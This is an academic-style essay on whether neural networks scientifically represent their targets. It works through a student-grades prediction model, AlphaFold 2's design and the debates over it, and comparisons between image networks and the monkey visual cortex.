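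Modellers get elementwise representation by choosing a few variables, restricting the relations between them, and either interpreting or removing any element that has no meaning. In many models, only some elements represent anything.

The team then trained a three-layer network on all 31 inputs. Its first layer alone has 31 × 31 = 961 weights. On students left out of training, the network had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the regression, or typical errors of about 3 and 4 grade points. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because the regression had only one input. A linear regression with many inputs had an error of 12.4, so about half of the improvement came from the extra information.

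None of the 961 weights has a fixed meaning, and the team chose the three layers for predictive accuracy, without a theory of how students learn. Some training methods work against elementwise representation. Dropout, for example, switches off random units, which discourages the network from relying on any single unit. Researchers have also found single units in image networks that respond to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and changing such units often doesn't affect the output as expected.

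Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that analysing single elements is a hopeless route to scientific inference. This is too strong in general, because a direction that combines many units may have a clearer meaning than any one of them. But their own proposal does not depend on this conclusion, since it requires only *holistic* representation, by the network as a whole.

### Why the whole function has a meaning

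The loss function links the network to the target. Suppose three students have identical records apart from their maths grades, which are 8, 11 and 14. The network receives the same input for all three, so it must give the same output. If it outputs 11, the squared errors are 9, 0 and 9, with a mean of 6. If it outputs 12, they are 16, 1 and 4, with a mean of 7. The mean squared error is lowest when the output is 11, the average of the three grades.

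The same holds in general. For students with record x and any output c,

E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)²

The first term on the right is the spread of grades among students with the same record, which no choice of c can change. The second term is zero exactly when c equals E[Y | X = x], the *conditional expectation*. The best predictor under squared error is therefore the function m(x) = E[Y | X = x], which gives the average maths grade of students with each record. These averages are facts about the students and don't depend on whether anyone trains a network.

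With other loss functions, the best predictor gives a different property of the target. It gives the median grade for absolute error and the probability of each class for cross-entropy, a loss used in classification.

A trained network, m̂, only approximates m, but its users can take its output as an estimate of the average grade. This reading serves as an interpretation key for the whole model. The account allows for error, since the network misrepresents the students if the estimate is wrong. A large prediction error does not by itself show misrepresentation, because students with the same record get different grades and even m would predict many of those grades wrongly.

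### From a question to a computation

The educator wants to know the average maths grade for each Portuguese grade, E[Y | Xₚ], where Xₚ is the Portuguese grade. The network's predictions are more specific because they depend on 31 inputs, so the educator averages them over students who share a Portuguese grade.

Suppose half the students with a 14 in Portuguese study little and average 11 in maths, while the other half study a lot and average 14. A perfect predictor that knows their study time outputs 11 or 14. The average of its outputs is 12.5, which is also the average maths grade of everyone with a 14 in Portuguese. Probability theory guarantees this through the *tower rule*:

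E[m(X) | Xₚ] = E[E[Y | X] | Xₚ] = E[Y | Xₚ]

Freiesleben and colleagues call such a computation a *property descriptor*. It is a continuous function g that takes a model and returns an answer, and g(m) must be the correct answer to the question about the target. g may also need facts about the inputs, in this case how study time and the other entries vary among students with the same Portuguese grade. Continuity matters because nobody has m. If g is continuous and m̂ is close enough to m, g(m̂) will be close to the right answer.

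The answer can be wrong for two reasons. Suppose the trained network outputs 11.5 and 14.5 for the two groups, so that its average over all students with a 14 in Portuguese would be 13.0. This is 0.5 too high, which is the *model error*. But the educator has records for only ten such students, six of whom study little. The network's average over these ten is 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 14.5 = 12.7, and the difference of 0.3 from 13.0 is the *estimation error*. The final answer is only 0.2 too high because the two errors happen to go in opposite directions.

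The real data included very few students at some grades. The team therefore made six copies of the data with the Portuguese grades shifted up or down by one, two or three points, reasoning that performance varies from day to day and teachers grade inconsistently. The rest of each record stayed the same, so the method is safe only if differences of up to three points are noise. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the data and refitting the model to see how much the answer varied.

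Maths grades appeared to depend on Portuguese grades only between 8 and 17, a pattern that a straight line could not have shown. The confidence intervals were narrow within that range but wide outside it, so the apparent lack of dependence outside it may not be real. Most of the uncertainty came from model error.

Even the narrow intervals deserve some caution because, as the team notes, resampling may underestimate the variation. The intervals are also valid only if the estimates are right on average over possible training sets. A network that made the same mistake each time it was retrained would give a narrow interval around a wrong answer. In the earlier version of the paper, Freiesleben and colleagues call the corresponding assumption about the learning algorithm strong and impossible to test.

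The educator may also ask whether the Portuguese grade contains information about maths that the other 30 inputs lack. Another descriptor, *conditional feature importance*, measures how much worse the predictions become when someone scrambles the Portuguese grade but preserves its relationship to the other inputs. If the other inputs already contain everything relevant, the predictions become no worse. In the example, they did become worse, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the change excluded zero.

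### Two networks that agree on every student

Many popular interpretability methods change one input and leave the others unchanged, which can mislead a scientist. Suppose a school also gives a reading test, and every student's reading score equals their Portuguese grade. Three students score 8, 12 and 16 on both, and the average maths grade of students with any given score is two points below that score. Network A subtracts 2 from the Portuguese grade and uses only that input, while Network B does the same with the reading score. Both output 6, 10 and 14 for the three students, and both are perfect predictors.

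A conditional summary averages the network's outputs for the students who actually have a given Portuguese grade. To vary only the Portuguese grade, the educator instead gives all three students the same one, keeps their reading scores at 8, 12 and 16, and averages the outputs.

| Portuguese grade | Conditional summary, A | Conditional summary, B | One input varied, A | One input varied, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
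| 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 10 |

The conditional summary is correct and is the same for both networks. Varying only the Portuguese grade suggests a strong association with maths for A and none for B, although the networks agree about every student who exists. The difference comes entirely from impossible students, such as one with a 16 in Portuguese and an 8 in reading. There is no limit to how large this disagreement can be. A third network that computes 5 × Portuguese − 4 × reading − 2 also fits all three students perfectly, but its average output is 30 when every Portuguese grade is set to 16, even though the maximum grade is 20.

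The one-input summary still describes the networks correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish a *model audit*, which examines the model itself, from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about its target. An auditor would want to know that B ignores the Portuguese grade, because B would fail if the school changed its reading test. Duede similarly distinguishes "model-directed" from "world-directed" interpretation. Many disputes over which interpretability method is right may come from mixing up these aims.

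However, the educator cannot tell from the conditional summary whether the Portuguese grade or the reading score matters, because both have the same curve. Conditional feature importance would be zero for each, since either can be worked out from the other.

### Causes, gaps and pictures

Property descriptors reveal associations. Even if students with good Portuguese grades tend to have good maths grades, tutoring students in Portuguese might not improve their maths. Similarly, a perfect conditional summary of the skin photographs would show an association between ink and melanoma.

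With further assumptions, a descriptor can sometimes estimate a causal effect. The summary that varies one input alone then becomes useful. It matches a standard formula for the effect of changing that input if the model predicts the conditional expectation correctly and the other inputs are the right ones to adjust for, so that no hidden common cause remains. These assumptions come from outside the network. They would not help in the invented school, because every student's Portuguese grade equals their reading score, so the data contain no evidence of what would happen if the two differed.

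More generally, the conditional expectation is defined only for records that can occur, and with finite data a network's output is well supported only near records that do occur. Elsewhere the output depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, its preference for some functions over others. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) gives a reason not to rely on this bias. He argues that networks can fit the same data in many ways, that training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions first, and that there is little pressure to unify them once prediction is good enough. If he is right, accuracy on ordinary students is weak evidence of accuracy on unusual ones.

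Images raise a different problem. The educator can average over students who share a Portuguese grade because the grade is an input to the network. A skin-cancer classifier receives only pixels, so someone would first have to say which arrays of pixels show an irregular border. Freiesleben and colleagues regard translating such concepts into pixels as one of the most pressing problems in their field. Until someone solves it, their method will work much better for tables than for photographs.

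### Whether the network is needed

Freiesleben and colleagues admit that the educator could have answered the main question without a network, by averaging the maths grades of students at each Portuguese grade. They also report early evidence that *targeted learning*, which estimates the quantity of interest more directly and corrects for bias, may be better for standard tasks such as measuring a feature's importance. They recommend an elementwise model whenever one predicts well enough.

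Studying a phenomenon through a network makes more sense when scientists already have a network they trained for prediction, or when they can use a model but not the data behind it. It can also help when inputs are cheap to collect but outcomes are expensive to collect or haven't happened yet, because the network can predict the missing outcomes. The school grades example doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions, so it is more useful for showing how the method works than for showing why scientists would need it.

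Kieval's worry about making surrogative inference trivial applies here too. An educator who reads 12.7 off the network and concludes that students with a 14 in Portuguese average about 12.7 in maths is doing something close to what Kieval calls the "bare form of surrogative inference". Freiesleben and colleagues can answer that the loss function and the tower rule justify the step. But the same justification covers any accurate predictor, including a long table of averages, so holistic representation is easy to achieve. The inference is trustworthy because of the evidence that the errors are small.

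*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It treats interpretability as how well a user can compute, approximate or describe a model, and regards this as independent of the model's scientific content. The grades network fits this distinction because nobody can describe it simply, yet its output has a stated meaning in terms of students.

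That content does not include a mechanism. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that scientific discovery depends on reusable explanatory mechanisms, not just mappings from inputs to predictions. Students at one school might do well in both subjects because fluent readers understand maths problems better, and at another because ambitious parents push them in both. If the two schools' records looked alike, the conditional expectation could be the same at both, and then every property descriptor would give the same answer for each school.

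## Whether AlphaFold 2 represents proteins

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and its designers at DeepMind built knowledge of proteins into the network's architecture. By contrast, nobody built a theory of learning into the grades network, and Esteva's team retrained a ready-made network for photographs on images of skin. Kieval thinks knowledge built into the architecture can partly make up for the lack of an interpretation of the network's parts, and can make the difference between representing a target and merely predicting it.

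### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a *residue*. They can easily find the order of the residues, but determining the shape by experiment may take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes a protein's sequence, a set of aligned sequences from related proteins and, where available, the structures of a few relatives. The network returns the position of every atom except hydrogen, and a confidence score for each residue.

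The aligned sequences carry information about shape because, as *Starting at Go* explains, residues that touch in the folded protein tend to vary together in evolution, even when they are far apart along the chain. For example, if residue 12 has a positive charge and residue 80 a negative one in most species, but both charges are reversed in a few, the two residues are probably in contact, since reversing only one charge would have made them repel each other.

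The main part of the network, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks that update two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues, or 10,000 entries for a protein of 100 residues. Each of these entries is a list of numbers about how the two residues are related, not simply a distance.

A table of pairs can easily describe something impossible. If residues i and k are 5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and k and j are 6 apart, then i and j can be at most 11 apart. This is the triangle inequality:

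d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j)

The designers therefore made the network update each pair by looking at triangles. In simplified form, one of these updates is

z(i, j) ← z(i, j) + Σ a(i, k) b(j, k), summed over every third residue k

where z(i, j) is the entry for residues i and j, and the network computes a and b from the entries for the other two sides, using learned weights. Kieval describes the design as requiring estimated distances to obey the triangle inequality, but this is too strong. Jumper and colleagues say only that the need for consistency inspired the updates. The formula brings together the entries that a consistency check would need, and training has to find weights that make good use of them.

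A second part of the network, the structure module, computes a shape from the tables. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with its own position and orientation, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves them step by step. It doesn't force neighbouring residues to stay joined. A conventional physics program repairs the broken bonds at the end, which makes the structure more chemically plausible but no more accurate.

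DeepMind entered the network in the 2020 round of CASP, a blind competition held every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organizers typically give out sequences whose structures are not yet public and allow three weeks for predictions. Across 87 protein domains, AlphaFold 2's median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On 3,144 more recent protein chains with no close relative in the training data, the network's median error was 1.46 ångströms.

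Since those results, the AlphaFold database has grown to more than 200 million predicted structures, and in 2024 AlphaFold 3 extended the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* (Buntz, 2026) reports that several open systems now roughly match AlphaFold 3 on standard tests of how small molecules bind, and that IsoDDE, a proprietary system from DeepMind's sister company, does much better on the hardest of these tests. In May, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) described an even larger open atlas of structures, made with a system called ESMFold2. DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team by August.

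### Kieval's dilemma

Kieval calls accounts of representation *substantive* if they rely on similarity, shared structure or denotation, and *deflationary* if, like Suárez's, they rely only on the practice of drawing inferences. He argues that generic networks do not represent their targets on substantive accounts, because nobody maps the networks' parts onto features of the targets. A scientific community may leave such a mapping implicit, but it has to exist.

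Deflationists can insist that surrogative inference involves reasoning about interpreted parts. Generic networks then fail again to qualify as representations, and philosophers have to say that a large class of successful scientific tools does not represent anything. Alternatively, deflationists can accept any practice of using one thing to draw conclusions about another, which lets generic networks qualify but makes surrogative inference trivial. Kieval finds neither option satisfying, but he allows that a network's *products* can be representations. On this view, the coordinates that AlphaFold 2 outputs represent a protein whether or not the network itself does.

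Kieval's solution depends on the choice of architecture. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so it can also memorize its examples or exploit accidental correlations. Designers reduce this risk by building in an inductive bias. If the bias fits what scientists already know about the target, they have some reason to expect that the trained network has learned structure that also holds in new cases. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization" of the target, and gives AlphaFold 2's triangles as an example. The modellers can't say what the network's internal variables mean, but they have used theory to restrict what the network can learn. Later evidence can defeat this reason, and modellers have to establish it separately for each problem. Kieval still thinks it distinguishes a network that represents its target from one that merely predicts well.

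### Five entitlements

Kieval takes the word "characterization" from Khalifa, Millson and Risjord. Their conditions for a justified answer, which Schelling's board might not meet, are five "entitlements" that a scientific community has to secure. They illustrate these with the Lotka–Volterra equations:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The equations have a solution in which nothing changes, with x = γ/δ and y = α/β. This solution describes animals only once somebody interprets x as the number of prey, y as the number of predators, α as the rate at which prey multiply, and so on. Interpreting the elements of a model appropriately is called *characterization*, and it needs scientific support. For example, the term αx on its own means that prey would multiply without limit, which no species does.

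Whether that falsehood matters depends on the question. *Relevance* requires that the conclusions answer the inquiry's questions, without idealizations that would spoil the answers. *Measurement* requires that the model's values come from reliable measurements. Ecologists tried to get such measurements for Canadian lynx and their prey from the Hudson's Bay Company's pelt records, and argued for decades about whether they had succeeded. The remaining two conditions are *derivation*, that the result follows from the model as interpreted, and *no defeaters*, that no other fact undermines the conclusion.

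Kieval grants that modellers can secure relevance and measurement through their choices of design and data, and that running a network is a simple kind of derivation. He thinks networks in general lack only characterization. AlphaFold 2 is a more complicated case.

It is easy to show that AlphaFold 2 is relevant for a biologist who wants to know a protein's final shape, but harder for one who wants to know how the protein folds. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to turn the state of the network after each Evoformer block into a shape. The network runs through its 48 blocks four times, so this gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. For one difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the pieces through many layers before settling on a structure. These intermediate structures are stages of a computation. Although they look like a film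 of a protein folding when viewed in order, training did not reward the network for following the route that a real protein takes.

The measurements behind AlphaFold 2 come from DNA sequencing and from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. These measurements can be insufficient when a protein has few known relatives. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 aligned sequences and improves little with more than about 100.

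Derivation involves more than reading off coordinates, because the confidence scores also need interpreting. The scores run from 0 to 100 and predict the result of a standard test that compares distances in the predicted structure with those in the real one. Across 10,795 chains, Jumper and colleagues found that

actual accuracy = 0.997 × predicted accuracy − 1.17

with a correlation of 0.76. A chain with a score of 90 should therefore have an actual accuracy of about 88.6. This is an interpretation key in the plainest sense, and they published evidence of how far to trust it.

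Some defeaters are also known. For example, AlphaFold 2 does much worse on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other, different chains. A biologist who knows a protein is of this kind should not draw the usual conclusion, even if the network runs correctly.

That leaves characterization, and AlphaFold 2 has more of it than Kieval's argument suggests. Each entry in the pair table corresponds to two particular residues, and each loose piece in the structure module corresponds to one. During training, a linear function also had to predict the distances between residues from the final pair table, so DeepMind in effect built a probe into the network. The designers therefore specified how some internal variables relate to the target before training began. Nobody knows what each number in an entry means, but ecologists don't have to interpret every intermediate step in solving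 the Lotka–Volterra equations either.

Kieval's own sources make it hard to treat characterization as all or nothing. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord say that scientists cannot justify a way of measuring until they have at least partly interpreted the variables. If networks lacked all characterization, they would lack measurement too. Kieval can grant them measurement only because their inputs and outputs already have meanings.

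Philosophers also disagree about whether characterization reintroduces denotation. Saying that an entry is "for" residues 12 and 80 sounds a lot like saying that it denotes them. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord reply that characterization connects parts of a model with words, and that how words refer to things is a separate problem that every account of models takes for granted. Sartori (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Smugglers of reference* that models inevitably denote. AlphaFold 2 does not settle the dispute, since both sides can describe what its designers did.

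### Whether the theory is needed

Termine and colleagues doubt that theory has the importance in machine learning that Kieval gives it. By *domain theory* they mean the laws and models of a science together with its background assumptions and vocabulary. A step in building a model is *theory-indifferent* if nobody has to refer to domain theory in order to carry it out. They contrast machine learning with the SIR model of an epidemic:

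dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − γI, dR/dt = γI

Here S, I and R are the shares of people who are susceptible, infected and recovered, β governs how fast the disease spreads, and γ how fast people recover. Writing these equations requires ideas about infection and immunity, whereas a network for predicting infections needs only data and an algorithm that suits the type of data, such as images or text.

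Termine and colleagues allow that theory can get into a network in other ways. A model is *theory-infected* when domain theory enters one of its components without playing any part in how people build the model. The structures in the Protein Data Bank are a likely example, because experimenters rely on known chemistry when they fit atoms to their measurements. A network trained on those structures would absorb some of that chemistry even if its designers knew none. Termine and colleagues also accept that scientists need theory to use a network's results.

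AlphaFold 2's designers deliberately built explicit knowledge of geometry and physics into the network. This does not by itself refute the claim that an accurate model can be built without theory, since those who make that claim accept that modellers sometimes use it. Jumper and colleagues say the built-in knowledge made the network learn far more efficiently from limited data. With structures for only about 100,000 different proteins, a generic network might well have failed, which would make the theory necessary in practice if not in principle.

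Later work gives some support to each side, because it kept some of the theory in AlphaFold 2 and showed that some was dispensable. The structure module of AlphaFold 2 guaranteed that rotating a protein would not change the prediction. Josh Abramson and colleagues dropped that guarantee in AlphaFold 3, yet the new model was more accurate overall. They kept the triangle updates.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Termine and colleagues want philosophers to stop asking whether machine learning depends on theory and to ask whether it *should*. Kieval answers that it should, because theory gives scientists more reason to trust the network. How much more depends on what else they know. For an ordinary protein, the blind tests give scientists much more reason to trust the network than the design of the Evoformer does, and the same results would be just as good a reason to trust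 a network with a generic design. Theory matters more where there are no tests, such as for a newly invented protein.

### The argument from success

Another argument is based on AlphaFold 2's accuracy rather than its design. Following Hilary Putnam, scientific realists often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. The philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel extend this argument to AI. They replace truth with accurate representation, because a network need not contain anything like a sentence that could be true. They argue that the successes of networks such as AlphaFold 2 would be just as miraculous if the networks did not represent their targets accurately. They claim only that this argument is as good as the traditional one, so someone who rejects both arguments can still agree with them.

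The simplest version of the argument commits the base rate fallacy. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 networks represent their targets accurately, and that 80 percent of those 10 succeed, compared with 10 percent of the other 990. Then 8 accurate networks and 99 others succeed, so fewer than 8 percent of the successful networks represent their targets accurately.

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel avoid the error by taking into account how often networks of the relevant kind succeed. If 45 percent do, and a is the share that represent their targets accurately, then

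0.8a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.45

so a = 0.5. The probability that a successful network represents its target accurately is then 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.45, or about 89 percent.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that inaccurate networks rarely succeed. If 40 percent of them succeed, the same calculation gives a = 0.125, and the probability falls to about 22 percent. The classifier that relied on ink and the pneumonia network both scored well using the wrong features, so the assumption can't be taken for granted. The assumption is more plausible for AlphaFold 2, which passed a blind test on new proteins, than for a network tested on photographs from the same clinics as its training images.

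The conclusion is also vague about what the network represents. If the conclusion means only that the output matches the positions of the atoms, CASP had already established that by measurement. The interesting claim is that the network contains accurate representations of whatever makes a protein take one shape instead of another, but predictive success alone doesn't show which representations it contains.

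In a later talk called *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, Rowbottom announced two objections to his earlier argument and a new version to meet them. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) develops this version, which concludes only that successful networks contain "quasi-representations", things that would be representations if they were also *about* something. This avoids the dispute over whether anything can be about a protein without a person using it that way, and makes the argument acceptable to some opponents of realism. But the conclusion is weaker, and someone still has to find out what the quasi-representations are.

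### Tests of learned physics

The most ambitious answer is that protein-folding networks have learned some physics. Physicists describe folding with an *energy function*, which assigns a number to every arrangement of a protein's atoms. The protein tends to settle into the arrangements with the lowest numbers. The first AlphaFold, from 2018, had an explicit substitute for this function. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, its network predicted distances and angles, and the program combined these into a potential and adjusted the structure to lower that potential. AlphaFold 2 has no such step, so if it uses an energy function, it must have learned one.

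There is some evidence that it did. AlphaFold 2 places hydrogen bonds well although nobody gave it a rule for scoring them. The effect of the aligned sequences also fits the idea. Jumper and colleagues reran AlphaFold 2 on the CASP proteins without certain sequence databases, and measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing one large database lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, removing another lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but fell by more than 20 points for a few. Jumper and colleagues suggested that the network needs the sequences to find roughly the right shape, and can then refine it without relying on them much.

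James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested this idea more directly in 2022. They collected candidate structures for proteins whose real shapes were known, some nearly right and others badly wrong. For each candidate, they gave AlphaFold 2 the protein's own sequence without any related sequences, and supplied the candidate where the network normally receives the structure of a related protein. They removed the candidate's side chains so that its atoms would not reveal which amino acid belonged where. They then scored each candidate using the network's confidence and how closely its output matched the candidate. These scores were as good at ranking the candidates by quality as the best specialized methods then available. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that AlphaFold 2 had learned an approximate energy function, and that it uses related sequences mainly to find a good starting point.

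This is good evidence that the network can recognize a plausible structure without evolutionary information, but weaker evidence that it has learned an energy function. Jumper and colleagues describe the network as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. In one of their examples, AlphaFold 2 correctly arranged a protein's side chains around a zinc atom, although it did not predict the zinc itself. There is no obvious reason why a true energy function for the chain alone would favour an arrangement with a gap for a missing metal atom, but we would expect this from a network that has learned what entries in the data bank look like.

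Experiments on binding sites support the same conclusion. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill studied networks, including AlphaFold 3, that predict how small molecules attach to proteins. In one case, they altered the site where the enzyme CDK2 binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the residues around the site with glycine, which has almost no side chain, and this removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another version they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill much of the pocket. The networks still tended to put ATP in the original site, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

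A network that had learned the forces between atoms should have responded to these changes. Instead, the networks behaved much as if they had learned that proteins of this family usually hold ATP in that spot. But the changes were drastic, and a real enzyme altered in this way might not fold at all, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how the networks handle one or two ordinary mutations.

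Results on unfamiliar molecules also suggest that the networks rely on familiar examples. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) reports that IsoDDE predicted 50 percent of structures correctly on systems entirely new to it, more than 26 percentage points better than AlphaFold 3, which therefore predicted less than 24 percent correctly. The figures come from the company that makes IsoDDE, and The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated them.

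AlphaFold 3 failed the binding-site test although it kept the triangle updates that Kieval cites. This is less surprising given that the triangle inequality holds for any three points in space, and so contains no chemistry. A design based on it gives some reason to think that a predicted shape will be geometrically possible, but none to think that the network has learned what keeps ATP in its binding pocket. If indirect characterization supports inferences at all, it supports only those that depend on the theory the designers built in. A chemist who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding needs a different reason to trust the network's prediction, and the CDK2 experiments are a reason not to trust it.

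## Matching image networks to the visual cortex

Neuroscientists who use a network as a model of the brain can record activity in parts of the brain and check whether the network's internal variables match it. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that recognize objects in photographs, which they compare with the part of a monkey's brain that does the same job. The model's target in this case is the monkey's visual system, not the chairs and faces in the photographs.

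### Fitting a layer to recorded neurons

Primates recognize objects using a series of brain areas called the *ventral visual pathway*. Signals from the eye reach area V1, where many neurons respond to edges at particular angles. The signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. A simple classifier can use the activity of IT neurons to identify what kind of object the animal is looking at. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron in this pathway with the same kind of formula that describes a unit in an artificial network. The formula leaves out a lot, including the timing of individual spikes.

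Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, in many positions and sizes and against unrelated backgrounds. The team averaged each site's firing rate from 70 to 170 milliseconds after an image appeared. They also ran the same images through a network and fitted, for each site,

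r(x) ≈ Σ wⱼ aⱼ(x), summed over the units j of one layer

where r(x) is the site's response to image x, aⱼ(x) is the activation of unit j, and the weights wⱼ are the ones that fit a sample of the images best. The weighted sum acts as a "synthetic neuron". Suppose the layer has two units, with weights of 4 and 2. If a new image produces activations of 3 and 1, the synthetic neuron predicts 14 spikes per second, and the team compares this with the recording. Only images left out of the fit count towards the score.

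A neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same image appears, and no model can predict this noise, so the team corrected the scores for it. If half of the variance at a site is noise and the synthetic neuron explains a quarter of the total variance, it has explained half of what is predictable and scores 50 percent. A network's score for a brain area is the median over the recorded sites.

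The team first tested thousands of small networks with random filter weights, varying 57 settings such as the number of layers. Networks that categorized objects better also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 when the team drew the settings at random, and 0.78 when they searched for settings that gave good categorization. They then built a larger, four-layer network, selecting it for accuracy on images of quite different objects. Its top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer explained 51.7 percent in V4, compared with 34.1 percent for the best other model. The team fitted only the final linear weights to the recordings.

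The network's match with V4 is more informative than its match with IT, because a hypothetical model given the category of every object predicts IT better than chance but explains almost nothing in V4. Correct classification therefore doesn't fully explain the network's match with V4, though it probably does explain the clusters in the last layer of Esteva's skin classifier.

Other studies have found the same order of layers. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that the first half of another network's layers predicted V4 better than the second half did, and that the reverse was true for IT. The best layers reached noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT, although the fit varied a lot. (Correlations look more impressive than shares of variance. A correlation of 0.88 corresponds to about 77 percent of the variance.)

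Another method compares a brain area with a network layer without matching units to neurons. Researchers measure how differently the brain area responds to the two images in each pair and put the results in a table called a *representational dissimilarity matrix*. They make the same kind of table for the layer and compare the two. Suppose the dissimilarity in the brain is 0.2 between two chairs, 0.9 between the first chair and a face, and 0.8 between the second chair and the face. If the network's values are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6, both tables rank the three pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1.

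Yamins and colleagues computed such a table from their synthetic neurons and found it very similar to the table for IT, even for categories they had left out of the fit. But because the tables do not show which unit corresponds to which neuron, they can support the claim that a layer as a whole corresponds to a brain area, but not claims about the layer's parts.

### When a variable corresponds to a part of the brain

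In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a test of whether a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon or only describes it. Under their *model-to-mechanism-mapping* requirement, or 3M, the model's variables must correspond to components, activities or organizational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well but would fail this test, because nothing in the heavens corresponds to its epicycles. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) uses a similar test for computer simulations in which many individuals follow simple rules, as the counters do on Schelling's board.

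On a strict reading, 3M requires something close to elementwise representation. The image networks fail this requirement because a synthetic neuron combines many units. One monkey's brain would also fail as a model of another's. The estimated number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people, so there is no general way to match the neurons of two brains one to one.

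The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins therefore relaxed the requirement in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). Their version, 3M++, first requires the model to be *runnable*, meaning that it takes the same kind of input as the animal and produces the behaviour of interest in new cases. A diagram with one box for each brain area would not qualify, because it cannot take in a photograph and produce an answer.

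It also requires *transform similarity*. Scientists must find out what kind of function is needed to predict one animal's neurons from another's, then use the same kind to map the model to an animal. If linear functions are needed between monkeys, then the linear fit that Yamins and colleagues used is legitimate for networks. A more flexible function would make a match easier to obtain and therefore less informative, because with no limits on the function, almost anything can be matched to anything.

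The two requirements together rule out some accurate models. For example, researchers trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the input-output behavior of a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. It did this well, but its layers don't correspond to seven subsystems of the cell, and its units don't correspond to molecules. Cao and Yamins consider this network, like those that predict protein structures, a useful predictor but not a model of the mechanism.

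Transform similarity also sets an upper limit on scores, since a model need not predict a monkey's responses better than another monkey's responses do. Cao and Yamins cite unpublished data in which one monkey's IT responses predicted another's with a correlation of about 0.8. They conclude that a network explaining about 50 percent of the variance in IT reaches about 87 percent of what is possible. But a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent of the variance, and 0.50/0.64 is only about 78 percent. Either way, the raw score understates how close the networks are to the limit, though they have not reached it. Cao and Yamins think better models will probably need feedback connections, which brains have and these networks lack.

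In DEKI's terms, the linear map is part of the key because it turns activations into claims about firing rates. Transform similarity partly addresses Millson and Risjord's objection to DEKI, because it provides a standard for the key that does not depend on the network. This standard is available only because the target is a population of similar animals.

The standard is also not fully settled. Under linear maps, V4 in one monkey is much closer to V4 in another monkey than to IT in the same monkey, which is evidence that these maps capture a real similarity. But Cao and Yamins admit that nobody had recorded enough neurons to establish exactly what kind of map is needed. They suspect that linear maps are somewhat too loose, because such maps can change the proportion of neurons that respond to faces.

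Some philosophers doubt that we should start from 3M. Ross argues that a mathematical model of neurons can explain their behaviour without meeting Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because it leaves out mechanistic detail as minimal models in physics do. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects that a faithful mapping shows only that a computational description is appropriate, not that the brain computes. Suárez could accept this point and still hold that the network represents the brain, since he too thinks representation depends on users.

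### What a high score leaves open

The scores do not distinguish models very well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared networks of different designs with human IT using dissimilarity matrices. It found that the networks all did about equally well once they were trained and their features and layers were reweighted to fit the brain data. This might mean that the networks share whatever matters for matching IT, or that the fitting hid their differences.

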